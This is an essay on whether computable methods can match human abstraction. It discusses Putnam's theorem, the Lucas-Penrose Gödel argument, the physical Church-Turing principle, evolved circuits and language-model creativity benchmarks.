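Putnam's theorem establishes that no computable learner is universal, because each one misses some computable pattern. This does not rule out a computable learner that matches people. The argument against AGI requires every computable learner to miss some pattern in H, the set of patterns that people can learn. If a fixed rule can list programs that always give an answer and together cover every pattern in H, one learner can identify everything in H by trying those programs in turn.

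Legg's search gives some idea of how unusual H would have to be. Legg's predictor can fail only on patterns that keep taking more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to produce their first n symbols. Someone who carried out one step every second for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which is fewer than 2<sup>32</sup>, so nobody could work out the first 32 symbols by hand in a lifetime if they took at least 2<sup>32</sup> steps to produce.

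A critic could answer that people recognize patterns without calculating them step by step, and so might learn some that would take anyone far too long to generate. No list of human achievements could prove this, because everything people have ever learned forms a finite record, and a program can reproduce any finite record, if only by storing it as a table. Nobody would call the table intelligent, since it contains no abstraction and would be useless for the next problem. But because it can reproduce the whole record, the critic needs evidence about how people think as well as examples of what they have worked out.

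## Whether human thought escapes those limits

Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern. This limit separates people from machines only if people can do something that no Turing machine can. Philosophers have looked for such an ability mainly in mathematics, where the limits of machines are known exactly.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

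Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. If the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 5, the formula "0 = 0" becomes 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 2,430, and anyone can recover the formula by factoring 2,430 into primes. Since the rules of proof only manipulate symbols, whether a formula has a proof in a system S becomes a question about arithmetic. Gödel used this to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when S cannot prove G. If S proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that G is false, a contradiction. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

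Lucas applies this to minds in five steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so somebody could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system S.
2. Every statement that the machine can produce as true is a theorem of S.
3. If S is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot produce it.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
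5. The machine is therefore not an adequate model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms, but the resulting machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Automating these additions also fails, as it does for Putnam's predictors, because the enlarged system would still have a Gödel sentence.

Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answers that this isn't necessary, because if a mind were a machine, it would be some particular machine, and a single difference would show that it was not that one. This is a good answer to Turing, but it depends on the fourth step.

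### Knowing that one is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and a machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes the Lucas–Penrose idea as the claim that people can intuit that many systems are consistent even though the systems cannot prove it.

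People have good reasons to think that familiar systems are consistent, but not that every system is. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Such a machine could have the axioms of ordinary arithmetic plus this conjecture. If the conjecture is false, arithmetic can verify that some even number is a counterexample by checking the smaller primes, so the axioms contradict each other. If the conjecture is true, the axioms are consistent. The machine's Gödel sentence is therefore true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody can see whether it is.

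If a person is a machine, the system whose consistency matters is the person's own reasoning. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes it as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects Lucas's answers. He says that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they give up when they notice them. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people would not. But a machine could also contain a contradiction it had not yet derived, and Rogers's machine would drop an assumption that led to one. Lucas also points out that Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent by using principles from outside it. But those principles must be consistent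 too, and people cannot check all of their own reasoning from outside it. Finally, Lucas suggests that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all, but the assumption could be false even if we have to make it.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection. A person might be a machine whose program is too complicated for anyone to understand, and then nobody could recognize its Gödel sentence. On this view, Lucas has shown only that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or one does but people cannot understand its specification. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help work out the sentence. They might well write it down, but they would still have to establish that the system was consistent.

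Some sentences also limit Lucas in the way that Gödel's sentence limits a machine. C. H. Whiteley proposed "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, but others can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges Lucas's argument in a different way, claiming that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert had in mind when he set out to secure the foundations of mathematics. Verifying consistency in this sense means showing that actual derivations do not end in contradiction, which requires less than proving the single arithmetical sentence that logicians usually use to express consistency. If that is right, machines can verify their own consistency in this sense, contrary to what Lucas supposed.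 But the paper accepts that a machine cannot prove the usual sentence, and Lucas's argument needs only one truth that the machine cannot prove. The objection about how people know that truth is therefore stronger.

According to Rapaport, most logicians think that Lucas and Penrose are wrong. If they are right, Gödel's theorem gives no reason to deny that people are machines, though this does not show that they are.

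### Mathematical insight

Even if people have no special access to Gödel sentences, they might still discover mathematics in a way that is not algorithmic. In 1939 Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, which arranges statements and diagrams so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. Rapaport considers the suggestion that ingenuity is computable and intuition is not.

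Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, thinks that people reach some geometric results through a form of spatial reasoning that evolved long before formal logic, and that digital computers cannot replicate it. In one of his examples, a single straight cut removes a corner from a solid with flat faces and no dents, and the problem is to work out how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change. Most people picture the cut. If three edges met at the corner, a small triangle replaces it, which adds two corners, three edges and one face. A cube goes from 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces to 10, 15 and 7. If *k* edges met there, the cut adds *k* − 1 corners, *k* edges and one face.

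A program could easily calculate the new numbers from a list of the solid's edges, but Sloman would reply that somebody had already turned the picture into a list. He asks how a mind comes to see that the result holds for every such solid. His question is a challenge for anyone explaining mathematical discovery, but it does not show that a program could not make the discovery. Rapaport answers, as he does to Landgrebe and Smith, that AI needs to match the results of human thought but not its steps.

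### Physics and life beyond computation

Penrose concluded that consciousness must depend on quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Existing quantum theory would not be enough for his argument, because quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can, although they compute some things much faster.

A recent proposal by Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, relies less on Gödel. They offer the conjecture that living things may exploit some physical process that no algorithm describes, but they begin with a strong case against it. An organism survives only if it responds reliably to its surroundings, which requires stable mechanisms of the kind algorithms describe. Any non-algorithmic influence would therefore have to be very small for the organism to survive.

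One of their examples comes from robotics. Researchers used simulated evolution to design circuits for robots that steer by sight, altering the properties and connections of individual transistors on a real chip. The successful circuits relied on stray electrical effects in that particular chip. They worked much worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same one, and the algorithmic versions derived from them did not produce the same behaviour.

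This shows that a circuit diagram can leave out something important, so a map of a brain's connections might not be enough to copy it. The missing part could still be computable, because stray electrical effects follow well-known equations. The difficulty may have been that nobody had measured the chip precisely enough.

They also cite randomness, such as the unpredictable timing of radioactive decay. A program cannot generate truly random events, but having them would not let a brain solve uncomputable problems. Suppose a device tosses coins as it works and gives the right answer to each question more than half the time. An ordinary program can always find the right answer, though much more slowly, by going through the possible series of tosses, adding up the probability of each answer, and stopping when one answer passes a half.

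Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are mainly concerned with agency, the ability to decide what to do. They argue that if every step in a brain follows computably from the one before, there is no gap in which a decision could change the outcome, so our experience of deciding must be false. Many philosophers would deny that a decision needs such a gap, since a person's choice can be their own because their reasons caused it. A random event in the gap would not obviously be a decision either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands do not claim that organisms solve problems like the halting problem, which they consider even less plausible than the idea that organisms fall short of Turing machines. Their conjecture, if true, might therefore matter a great deal to the philosophy of mind without giving people any problem-solving ability that computers lack.

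### The physical Church–Turing principle

People who think the brain is computable usually appeal to physics. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. He showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems in his strict sense, and he introduced the universal quantum computer as a machine that can. The difference between the machines matters little to whether the brain is computable, because a Turing machine with enough time can calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's results to any desired accuracy.

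In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith set out how the principle applies to the brain:

1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup> turns the state of an isolated system into its state after a time t, where H represents the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
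3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any accuracy, so nothing rules out simulating a brain in principle.

Landgrebe and Smith reply first that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and that existing physics gives only very incomplete models outside artificial or idealized settings. The principle is indeed unproven, but Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that nobody has disproved it either. Some mathematical models in physics contain unsolvable problems, but these models rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature.

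Landgrebe and Smith then argue that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state. A brain has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the formula for an isolated system would have to cover the surroundings too. This is a strong objection to any plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but it concerns what people can find out. They go further when they write that processes nobody can model mathematically are not computable. A suitable program can exist even if nobody can identify it. For example, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, although nobody knows which.

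Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and would not predict an open world. That is true, but a person's life is also a single history, and people act intelligently without being able to predict the world. If the simulation included the laws by which the brain responds to its surroundings, it could also receive different signals and respond as the brain would.

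### Simulating a process and being a computation

Jaeger and colleagues object to the principle on other grounds. Church and Turing described how people calculate by following rules, not how brains or the physical world work. Even if a program can simulate a physical process, the process itself need not be a computation. Jaeger and colleagues call assuming otherwise the equivalence fallacy, a term from the philosopher Jack Copeland, and compare it to confusing a map with the territory.

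Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give the example of James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can describe it with equations and write a program that does the same job, but the governor follows no instructions. Its weight and shape determine how it moves, and it works much better than the program would.

The distinction is sound, and even a perfect computer simulation of a brain would not prove the common inference that thinking consists of running a program. But the third premise of the argument against AGI is about what computable methods can achieve, so it matters only whether what the brain does is computable.

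Whether a simulation achieves the same thing as the original depends on what is being simulated. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and Rapaport's example, a program that composes in the style of Bach, writes real music, good or bad. A simulated storm, however, makes nobody wet. Finding an abstraction seems more like writing music than like raining, because other people can use the result. A critic might insist that only a living thing can *understand* the abstraction, but even if that were true, the program could still solve the problem.

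### The finite brain

Another argument for computability needs much less physics. Consider a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Four lines describe everything it can do:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Locked |

For any device with finitely many distinguishable states and inputs, a table can list the next state for each combination of state and input, and a program can follow that table. A brain is finite, and random disturbances inside it would swamp extremely small differences between its states, so it plausibly has only finitely many states that affect what it does. If chance plays a part, the table can list the probabilities of possible next states instead of a single next state.

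The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Boyer's simpler 1983 version, which relies only on the fact that a machine could store the finite record of everything a person produces. Lucas replied that the question is whether a computer can copy him while he is alive and could still do many different things. This answers Boyer well, because a record of one life does not include what the person would have done in other circumstances. It does not answer the argument from states, whose table covers every possible series of inputs.

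A finite table could hold all of a person's responses even if the brain were not finite. Suppose an examiner sends someone ten yes/no signals, one after another, and the person answers each before the next arrives. The person might have to answer any of 2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 different series of signals, so a table with 2,046 entries can hold the response to every one. A finite table could also cover a whole lifetime of signals if the person can tell only finitely many of them apart, though a table for just 300 yes/no signals would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

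A person answers only finitely many questions in any finite period, so some lookup table would match all of their answers. Nobody could build or fill in such a table, and like a stored record, it would contain no abstraction. Its existence also doesn't show how the person thinks. A box containing an oracle that solves the halting problem would also answer only finitely many questions in any finite period, so some table would match it perfectly too. Because the same argument applies to a box that does something uncomputable, it cannot show that a brain works by computation.

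The finite-brain argument therefore establishes that a program with a person's behaviour exists, but not that a reasonably short one does. A defender of the third premise can accept that the table exists and say that only a compact program would count as abstracting. To show that a compact program exists, an opponent needs something like Deutsch's principle, which would let a program calculate the brain's behaviour from its present state and a few general laws instead of listing every response.

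### Paper and other people

Few people do difficult work entirely in their heads. A device with a fixed number of states cannot check whether every opening bracket has a closing one in a text of any length, because it eventually runs out of states for counting. A person with a pencil can keep a tally for as long as the paper lasts.

The argument from a finite table doesn't cover everything that a person with unlimited paper can do. But a finite set of states with unlimited paper is a Turing machine. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "and subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine". If the brain has finitely many states, unlimited paper lets the person work on an unbounded range of problems, but all of the person's methods are still computable.

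Rapaport mentions an idea, suggested by some of Gödel's remarks, that mathematicians working together might form a larger mind, in which each can learn from others what they could not have proved alone. Computers can do this too, since one can prove another's Gödel sentence. But if every member of a group follows a program, a single program can reproduce the whole group by running each member in turn and passing on the messages. A group can therefore do more than any one of its members, but it can go beyond computation only if some member, or something in the outside world, already does. If the outside world is the source, a computer with the same access to it would benefit too.

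### Who has to prove what

Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent moves first. The opponent specifies a machine that is supposed to match the mind, and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. Under these rules, if no machine survives, the view that minds are machines is false. The rules favour Lucas, because someone can reasonably believe that a program matching the mind exists without being able to write it down.

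Hassabis would put the burden of proof on those who think human thought goes beyond computation. Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, quotes him as saying that "nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far". Walczak objects that people can sense whether a joke or a new interpretation of a concerto will work without simulating the audience, and that nobody knows how to give a machine this ability. But he also says that nobody understands how people do it, so he can't rule out that they do it by computation. Hassabis's remark doesn't prove that they do, either, and he acknowledges that there may be limits.

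The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says AGI is impossible because no computable method can match human abstraction has to show that people do something uncomputable. Anyone who says AGI must be possible because brains are physical has to defend Deutsch's principle or something close to it. A person who finds both cases unproven does not have to show anything.

Observing what people do cannot settle whether human thought escapes the limits of computation. Suppose a woman correctly answers a million questions about whether particular programs ever stop. A program could give the same answers from a stored list. Examiners would also have to check her answers. If she says a program stops, they can confirm it by running the program for long enough. If she says it never stops, they need a proof, and if they accept only proofs that follow fixed rules, a computer could find the same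 proof by searching through all such proofs in order. Given enough time, a machine could therefore reach any answer the examiners could confirm.

Her speed might still convince scientists that something remarkable was happening. But to conclude that it was uncomputable, they would need a well-tested theory of how her brain worked, in which a process with no algorithm guided her answers. Penrose was looking for such a theory, and nobody has found one yet.

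## Whether what cannot be listed in advance can still be computed

The argument from affordances against AGI needs no special physics. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list an ordinary object's uses in advance, and they infer that no algorithm can find new ones.

If something cannot be listed in advance, it does not generally follow that it cannot be computed. An algorithm is a rule for handling whatever input arrives, so nobody has to list the inputs first. A sorting program, for example, can alphabetize names that nobody had listed when the program was written. Roli and colleagues have a more specific worry, that a new use may involve a category the program's language cannot express. Whether this happens depends on how general the language is and on how the program distinguishes good ideas from bad ones.

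### Every use in one list

A short program can print every English sentence by printing each word in a dictionary, then every pair of words, then every string of three, and so on. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>28</sup> strings of seven words, including "Crack a coconut on an engine block". The program will also print a description of every other use of an engine block that can be put in those words, including uses nobody has thought of. Printing strings of letters instead would allow for words that do not exist yet.

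So generating candidates is easy. But almost all of them are useless, and at a billion strings a second, the seven-word strings alone would take about 300 billion years to generate. The program also cannot rank "crack a coconut on an engine block" above "crack an engine block on a coconut".

Roli and colleagues could therefore keep a weaker form of their premise. A rule can list a set that contains all the uses, but perhaps no rule can list the uses and nothing else, just as no rule can list exactly the programs that never stop. Solving a problem requires only a way to check candidates, most obviously by trying them, and not a rule of that kind. A machine that tried the suggestions in turn would collect successful uses one at a time, which is also how people learn what they can do with a screwdriver.

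The number of candidates is the main practical difficulty. Suppose a robot has 40 objects and knows 25 ways to apply an object to a coconut, such as hitting, pressing and sawing. Trying all 1,000 candidates at one a minute would take about 17 hours. If the solution needs four steps in sequence, there are 10<sup>12</sup> candidates, and trying them all would take about 1.9 million years. A well-chosen language shortens the search, but a programmer who includes "hit" among the 25 ways has already supplied part of the solution.

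### What the test has to contain

Roli and colleagues ask how a robot could know that it should look for something hard and sharp. A robot that tests only results does not need to know this. It could put a bowl on a scale under the coconut and count an attempt as a success if the scale shows that milk has run into the bowl. The scale gives the same reading whatever broke the nut, so no one has to list corners, hardness or engine blocks in the test.

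After several successes, the robot could compare its sensor readings for the objects that worked with its readings for the others. A pattern that reliably separated the two groups would serve as a new category, even if nobody had named it. This partly answers what Roli and colleagues call the symbol grounding problem, which includes how a robot could tell which patterns in its sensations and movements deserve a new concept. The answer is partial because the robot needs some successes first, which might take a very long time.

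They could reply that somebody still has to choose the language and the test. They point out that a four-legged robot can learn to walk by maximizing its speed or a more general score for coordinated movement, but its designers choose the score in both cases. They also doubt that designers could avoid choosing, because for a program with no bias, every accidental regularity would be as meaningful as any other, and so none would be meaningful.

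People do not choose their bodies or their first goals either, and where a goal comes from does not determine what a computable method can achieve. The third premise of the argument against AGI depends on whether a fixed set of actions and a fixed test limit a search to properties its designers had thought of.

### Circuits that used what their designers left out

Two experiments with electronic circuits show that they do not. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. A string of 1,800 bits specified the arrangement of 100 cells on the chip. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip, and measured how differently the circuit responded to the two tones. It then bred 50 new strings,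 mostly from the best ones, with some random changes, and repeated the process.

After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. An engineer would normally have used a clock to time the signals, but Thompson had not supplied one. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed their values. Like the evolved robot circuits that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe, this one apparently relied on physical side effects that the chip's digital description leaves out.

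In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger case from their attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The computer could connect transistors by opening and closing switches, and it scored each arrangement on its output. One successful circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from a nearby computer, which it amplified instead of generating its own signal.

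This was a new use for a circuit board by the standard of Roli and colleagues. The program could represent only switch positions and the score for each result, not radio waves or aerials. The new property affected the scores through the measurement. This refutes the claim that a program can exploit only the properties of the world that its designers represented.

Both searches had an advantage over the robot with the coconut, because imperfect circuits earned partial scores that indicated progress. Roli and colleagues could also point out that people, not the program, realized that the circuit was a radio. The program could not have applied its discovery to any other problem, and a circuit that works only near a particular computer is almost the opposite of an abstraction. The experiments show that a computer can find an unforeseen use by trial and error, but not that it can understand what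 else the discovery is good for.

### Language models and improvised tools

Language models, by contrast, have learned from descriptions of a vast number of objects, so they do not have to search blindly, but in most tests they cannot try out their ideas. Some of these tests measure only how well they generate candidates. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) asked models for unusual uses of sixteen common objects and told them the ideas did not have to be practical.

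*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people and language models find practical solutions to everyday problems. The language model GPT-4 wrote the problems and then made them harder, first by adding a detail that ruled out an earlier solution and then by adding irrelevant objects. Human checkers kept 1,683 problems and judged that 22% of them had no solution. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen answer from the 252 human participants was right 65.1% of the time, while most models were right between 35% and 42% of the time. The models often proposed physically impossible steps, such as GPT-4's suggestion to lift an egg yolk with chopsticks.

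GPT-4 was better at generating solutions than these results suggest. When Tian and colleagues compared several answers to each problem, GPT-4 was slightly more likely than the average person to produce a correct solution, though often an inefficient one. It did worse overall because it rarely recognized when a problem had no solution.

*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) is a more recent comparison with people. It used 20 questions, each of which set a goal and took away the usual tool. For example, the options for driving in a nail without a hammer might include a screwdriver, which people associate with hammers, and a saucepan. The saucepan is the right choice because it is heavy, solid and flat, even though people don't associate it with hammers. Two of the four options in each question were unsuitable objects associated with the task. Guessing among the four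 would give a score of 25%.

The 100 human participants averaged about 86%. GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it answered immediately. When instructed to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, which was not significantly different from the human average. In a second experiment, adding five objects made the task significantly harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still did well above chance.

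The 85% figure is rough because it comes from ten runs of one model on the same 20 questions. The test also supplied the candidate uses, so it measured how well people and models recognize a good use, not whether they would have thought of it. The result is still relevant to the argument from affordances, because recognizing a good use is the part that a program for printing sentences cannot do.

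A model might also score well because the answers were in its training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, across six leading models. Gjerde and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing new questions in which the wrong objects often appear alongside the usual tool. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have memorized the questions. It may still have learned from descriptions of similar improvisations, such as hammering a nail with a saucepan, but some of the human participants may have heard of them too.

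Models do much worse when they have to say which part of an object would work. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to describe about 3,800 household objects, divide them into 26,000 parts and record 157,000 uses. They then worked backwards from particular uses to create about 14,000 tasks. In one illustration, someone opens a sealed box with the tip of a key. Ten models received descriptions of every object in the scene, including the properties of each part, and had to choose an object and a part. On average, they chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19%.

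The models did better when the intended use was common in the database, as we would expect if they relied on uses they had read about, although common uses may also be easier to work out. Asking for more careful reasoning did not solve the problem. In a preliminary trial with 100 MacGyver tasks, a model that had to list the parts and properties of each object gave answers that were slightly more feasible but less creative.

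The low scores in CreativityBench may also be due to its scoring, which accepts only one object and part for each task. A model that found a different workable solution would get no credit. A language model judged that no alternative was better than the accepted answer. The main results compare models only with one another, so they do not show how much people would agree with the accepted answers.

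*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that even when models can see the objects, they may still propose a plausible use without checking that the relevant part has the properties it needs. Like most of the errors in MacGyver, this is a failure of recognition. None of these tests let the model try its idea and see what happens, as the robot could.

### Programs that keep producing new problems

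In all of these experiments, people set the problem. Some AI researchers want programs that also keep finding new problems for themselves, a property they call open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it in terms of an observer who watches a system's products appear one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. On average, two conditions must hold:

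- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later product T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if the observer sees more products before making the prediction, so that t increases while T stays the same, ℓ(t, T) falls.

An error of T − t satisfies both conditions. After 10 products, the observer's error is 10 for product 20 and 20 for product 30, so later products are harder to predict. After 15 products, the error for product 20 falls to 5, so observing more products improves the prediction.

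The definition excludes the program that prints every sentence, because an observer who works out its rule can predict everything that follows. It also excludes a television showing random noise, because the observer has nothing more to learn after learning the probabilities. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the output may stay novel, but past channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so the definition excludes this case too.

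Open-endedness therefore depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows them all. Roli and colleagues could object, as they do about chess programs, that the output still follows from the program. But people can still learn from such output, and a superior observer might be able to predict human inventions too.

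*OpenSIR* (2025) describes a system that aims at this kind of open-endedness in mathematics. A single language model both sets problems and solves them, without any answers from people. It repeats four steps:

1. In the role of teacher, the model writes new problems after seeing examples from a pool of earlier ones.
2. In the role of student, it attempts each problem several times. The most common answer becomes the official one, and the level of agreement shows how reliable it is.
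3. The system scores the student's answers for correctness and the teacher's problems for novelty. A novel problem has a suitable level of difficulty and involves different concepts from earlier problems.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that scored well, adjusts the model in both roles.

For example, if five of eight attempts give the answer 12, the system treats 12 as correct. If all eight agree, the problem might be too easy to teach the model anything, and if all eight differ, it might be too hard or make no sense. Nobody has to list the problems beforehand. Recognition is again the weak point, because the system would reward a mistake that the model made in most of its attempts.

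Other systems of this kind have produced new behaviour for a while and then slowed down. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to perform tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds. It had 25 billion task variants to learn from, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Another system, POET, gradually alters simulated terrains while it trains agents to cross them. It sometimes moves an agent to a different terrain, and agents trained this way have crossed terrains that direct training could not prepare them for. Hughes and colleagues still expect POET to run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain that its designers' description allows.

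This agrees with Roli and colleagues' argument that the designers' initial choices limit what simulated evolution can produce. A system that wrote its environments in a general-purpose programming language would not have that limit, but it would have to choose among all computable environments, most of which would teach it nothing.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) addresses this choice. Most earlier measures of interestingness could be applied only after a system had learned something, but a self-improving system must predict what it will be able to learn before it spends much computing time. The paper claims to prove that the main predictor of future progress is how long the system has gone without making progress.

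Improvement can also be confined to one field. *Hyperagents* (2026) explains that earlier self-improving agents mostly worked on coding. When such an agent becomes a better programmer, it also becomes better at rewriting its own program, so one improvement leads to another. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at rewriting itself.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in it. They allow that new data, or new material in the model's instructions, could change this. They expect the fastest route to open-endedness to resemble science, with a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them against evidence. A similar process of generating and testing produced the radio, but this system would have some basis for choosing what to test.

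### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

Roli and colleagues maintain that no algorithmic system can evolve in a truly open-ended way. A theorem in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) may seem to support them. It connects open-ended evolution with undecidability. A problem is undecidable, as the halting problem is, if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

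Hernández-Orozco and colleagues start with a weak definition. A system is open-ended if it will always later reach a state more complex than its current one. A program that prints all strings in order satisfies this definition if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, because it will always later print a more complex string. They think the definition is too easy to satisfy, so they propose a strong version in which complexity must keep growing without large drops.

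They also use measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, divides a short description of an object into a part that captures its structure and a part with no pattern, and counts only the length of the first. A trillion coin tosses therefore have little sophistication, although their Kolmogorov complexity is very high.

The theorem concerns systems that adapt to a changing environment. A system counts as adapted at a given time if a short program can reconstruct the environment from the system's state. Suppose a computable system is adapted at an endless series of times, δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub>, δ<sub>3</sub> and so on, and its states at those times show strong open-endedness. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that no program can then calculate δ<sub>i</sub> from i.

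In outline, the proof assumes that a program can calculate each time δ<sub>i</sub>. The system's state at that time could then be found by calculating δ<sub>i</sub> and running the system until then. The program and the system's rules are the same for every i, so the only new information in each description is the number i. Infinitely many of these numbers have no pattern, so they add almost no structure. The sophistication of the adapted states would therefore keep returning to a low level, which contradicts the assumption of strong open-endedness. A further result shows that no program can produce even an infinite selection of the times.

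The system is still computable, because a program can calculate each of its states in turn. But no program can identify all the states in which the system is adapted. The theorem is therefore a precise example of the gap between generating and recognizing. An online review of the paper on relevance realization by Jaeger and colleagues cites the theorem to argue that life is hypercomputational, meaning that it does something no Turing machine can do. The theorem does not support this view, because it applies to systems that an ordinary computer could run.

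Being computable does limit how open-ended such systems can be. The sequence of all times 1, 2, 3 and so on is easy to compute, so the complete history of a computable system cannot show strong open-endedness by these measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of a strongly open-ended system, based on a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but running it would require solving the halting problem.

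Roli and colleagues could use this limit only if they could show that living things exceed it. Nobody can calculate the sophistication of a real organism, and the history of life includes mass extinctions as well as increases in complexity. The theorem also concerns an infinite series of adapted states, so it does not apply to the finite number of good ideas people have had to recognize.

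## Whether broad competence needs abstraction, and what tests show

The second premise of the argument against AGI is that handling an unbounded range of problems requires abstraction across them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that does without abstraction. Its programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, since its programmers had worked out every reply.

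Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too big. The same problem arises with coloured grids. The largest grids in ARC, Chollet's collection of puzzles, have 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell has one of ten colours, so there are 10<sup>900</sup> possible grids of that size, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A table showing what each grid looks like after every red cell turns blue would need 10<sup>900</sup> entries, but a program can make the change in one line.

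A machine with room for a billion entries would have to use each one for an average of 10<sup>891</sup> grids, so any real machine that handles all the grids has to abstract. This supports a weak form of the second premise. However, the one-line program also abstracts over all the grids, and it can only turn red cells blue. The size of the table doesn't show whether broad competence requires one abstraction that covers every problem or a separate one for each kind of problem.

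### One abstraction or many

LeCun thinks broad competence takes many levels of abstraction. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that scientists make predictions by finding a description that leaves out whatever they cannot predict. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. He sees the sciences as a hierarchy that runs from particles through molecules and cells to societies, in which each higher level drops more detail and allows predictions further ahead. Quantum physics could in principle describe two people talking, but psychology is far more useful for predicting what they will do.

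Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, conclude that engineers should build many specialised systems that adapt quickly. They cite AlphaFold, a program built to predict the shapes of proteins, which did so far better than earlier methods. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task. They also note that some large AI models send each input to one of several specialised parts, and take this as a sign that even apparently general models specialise internally.

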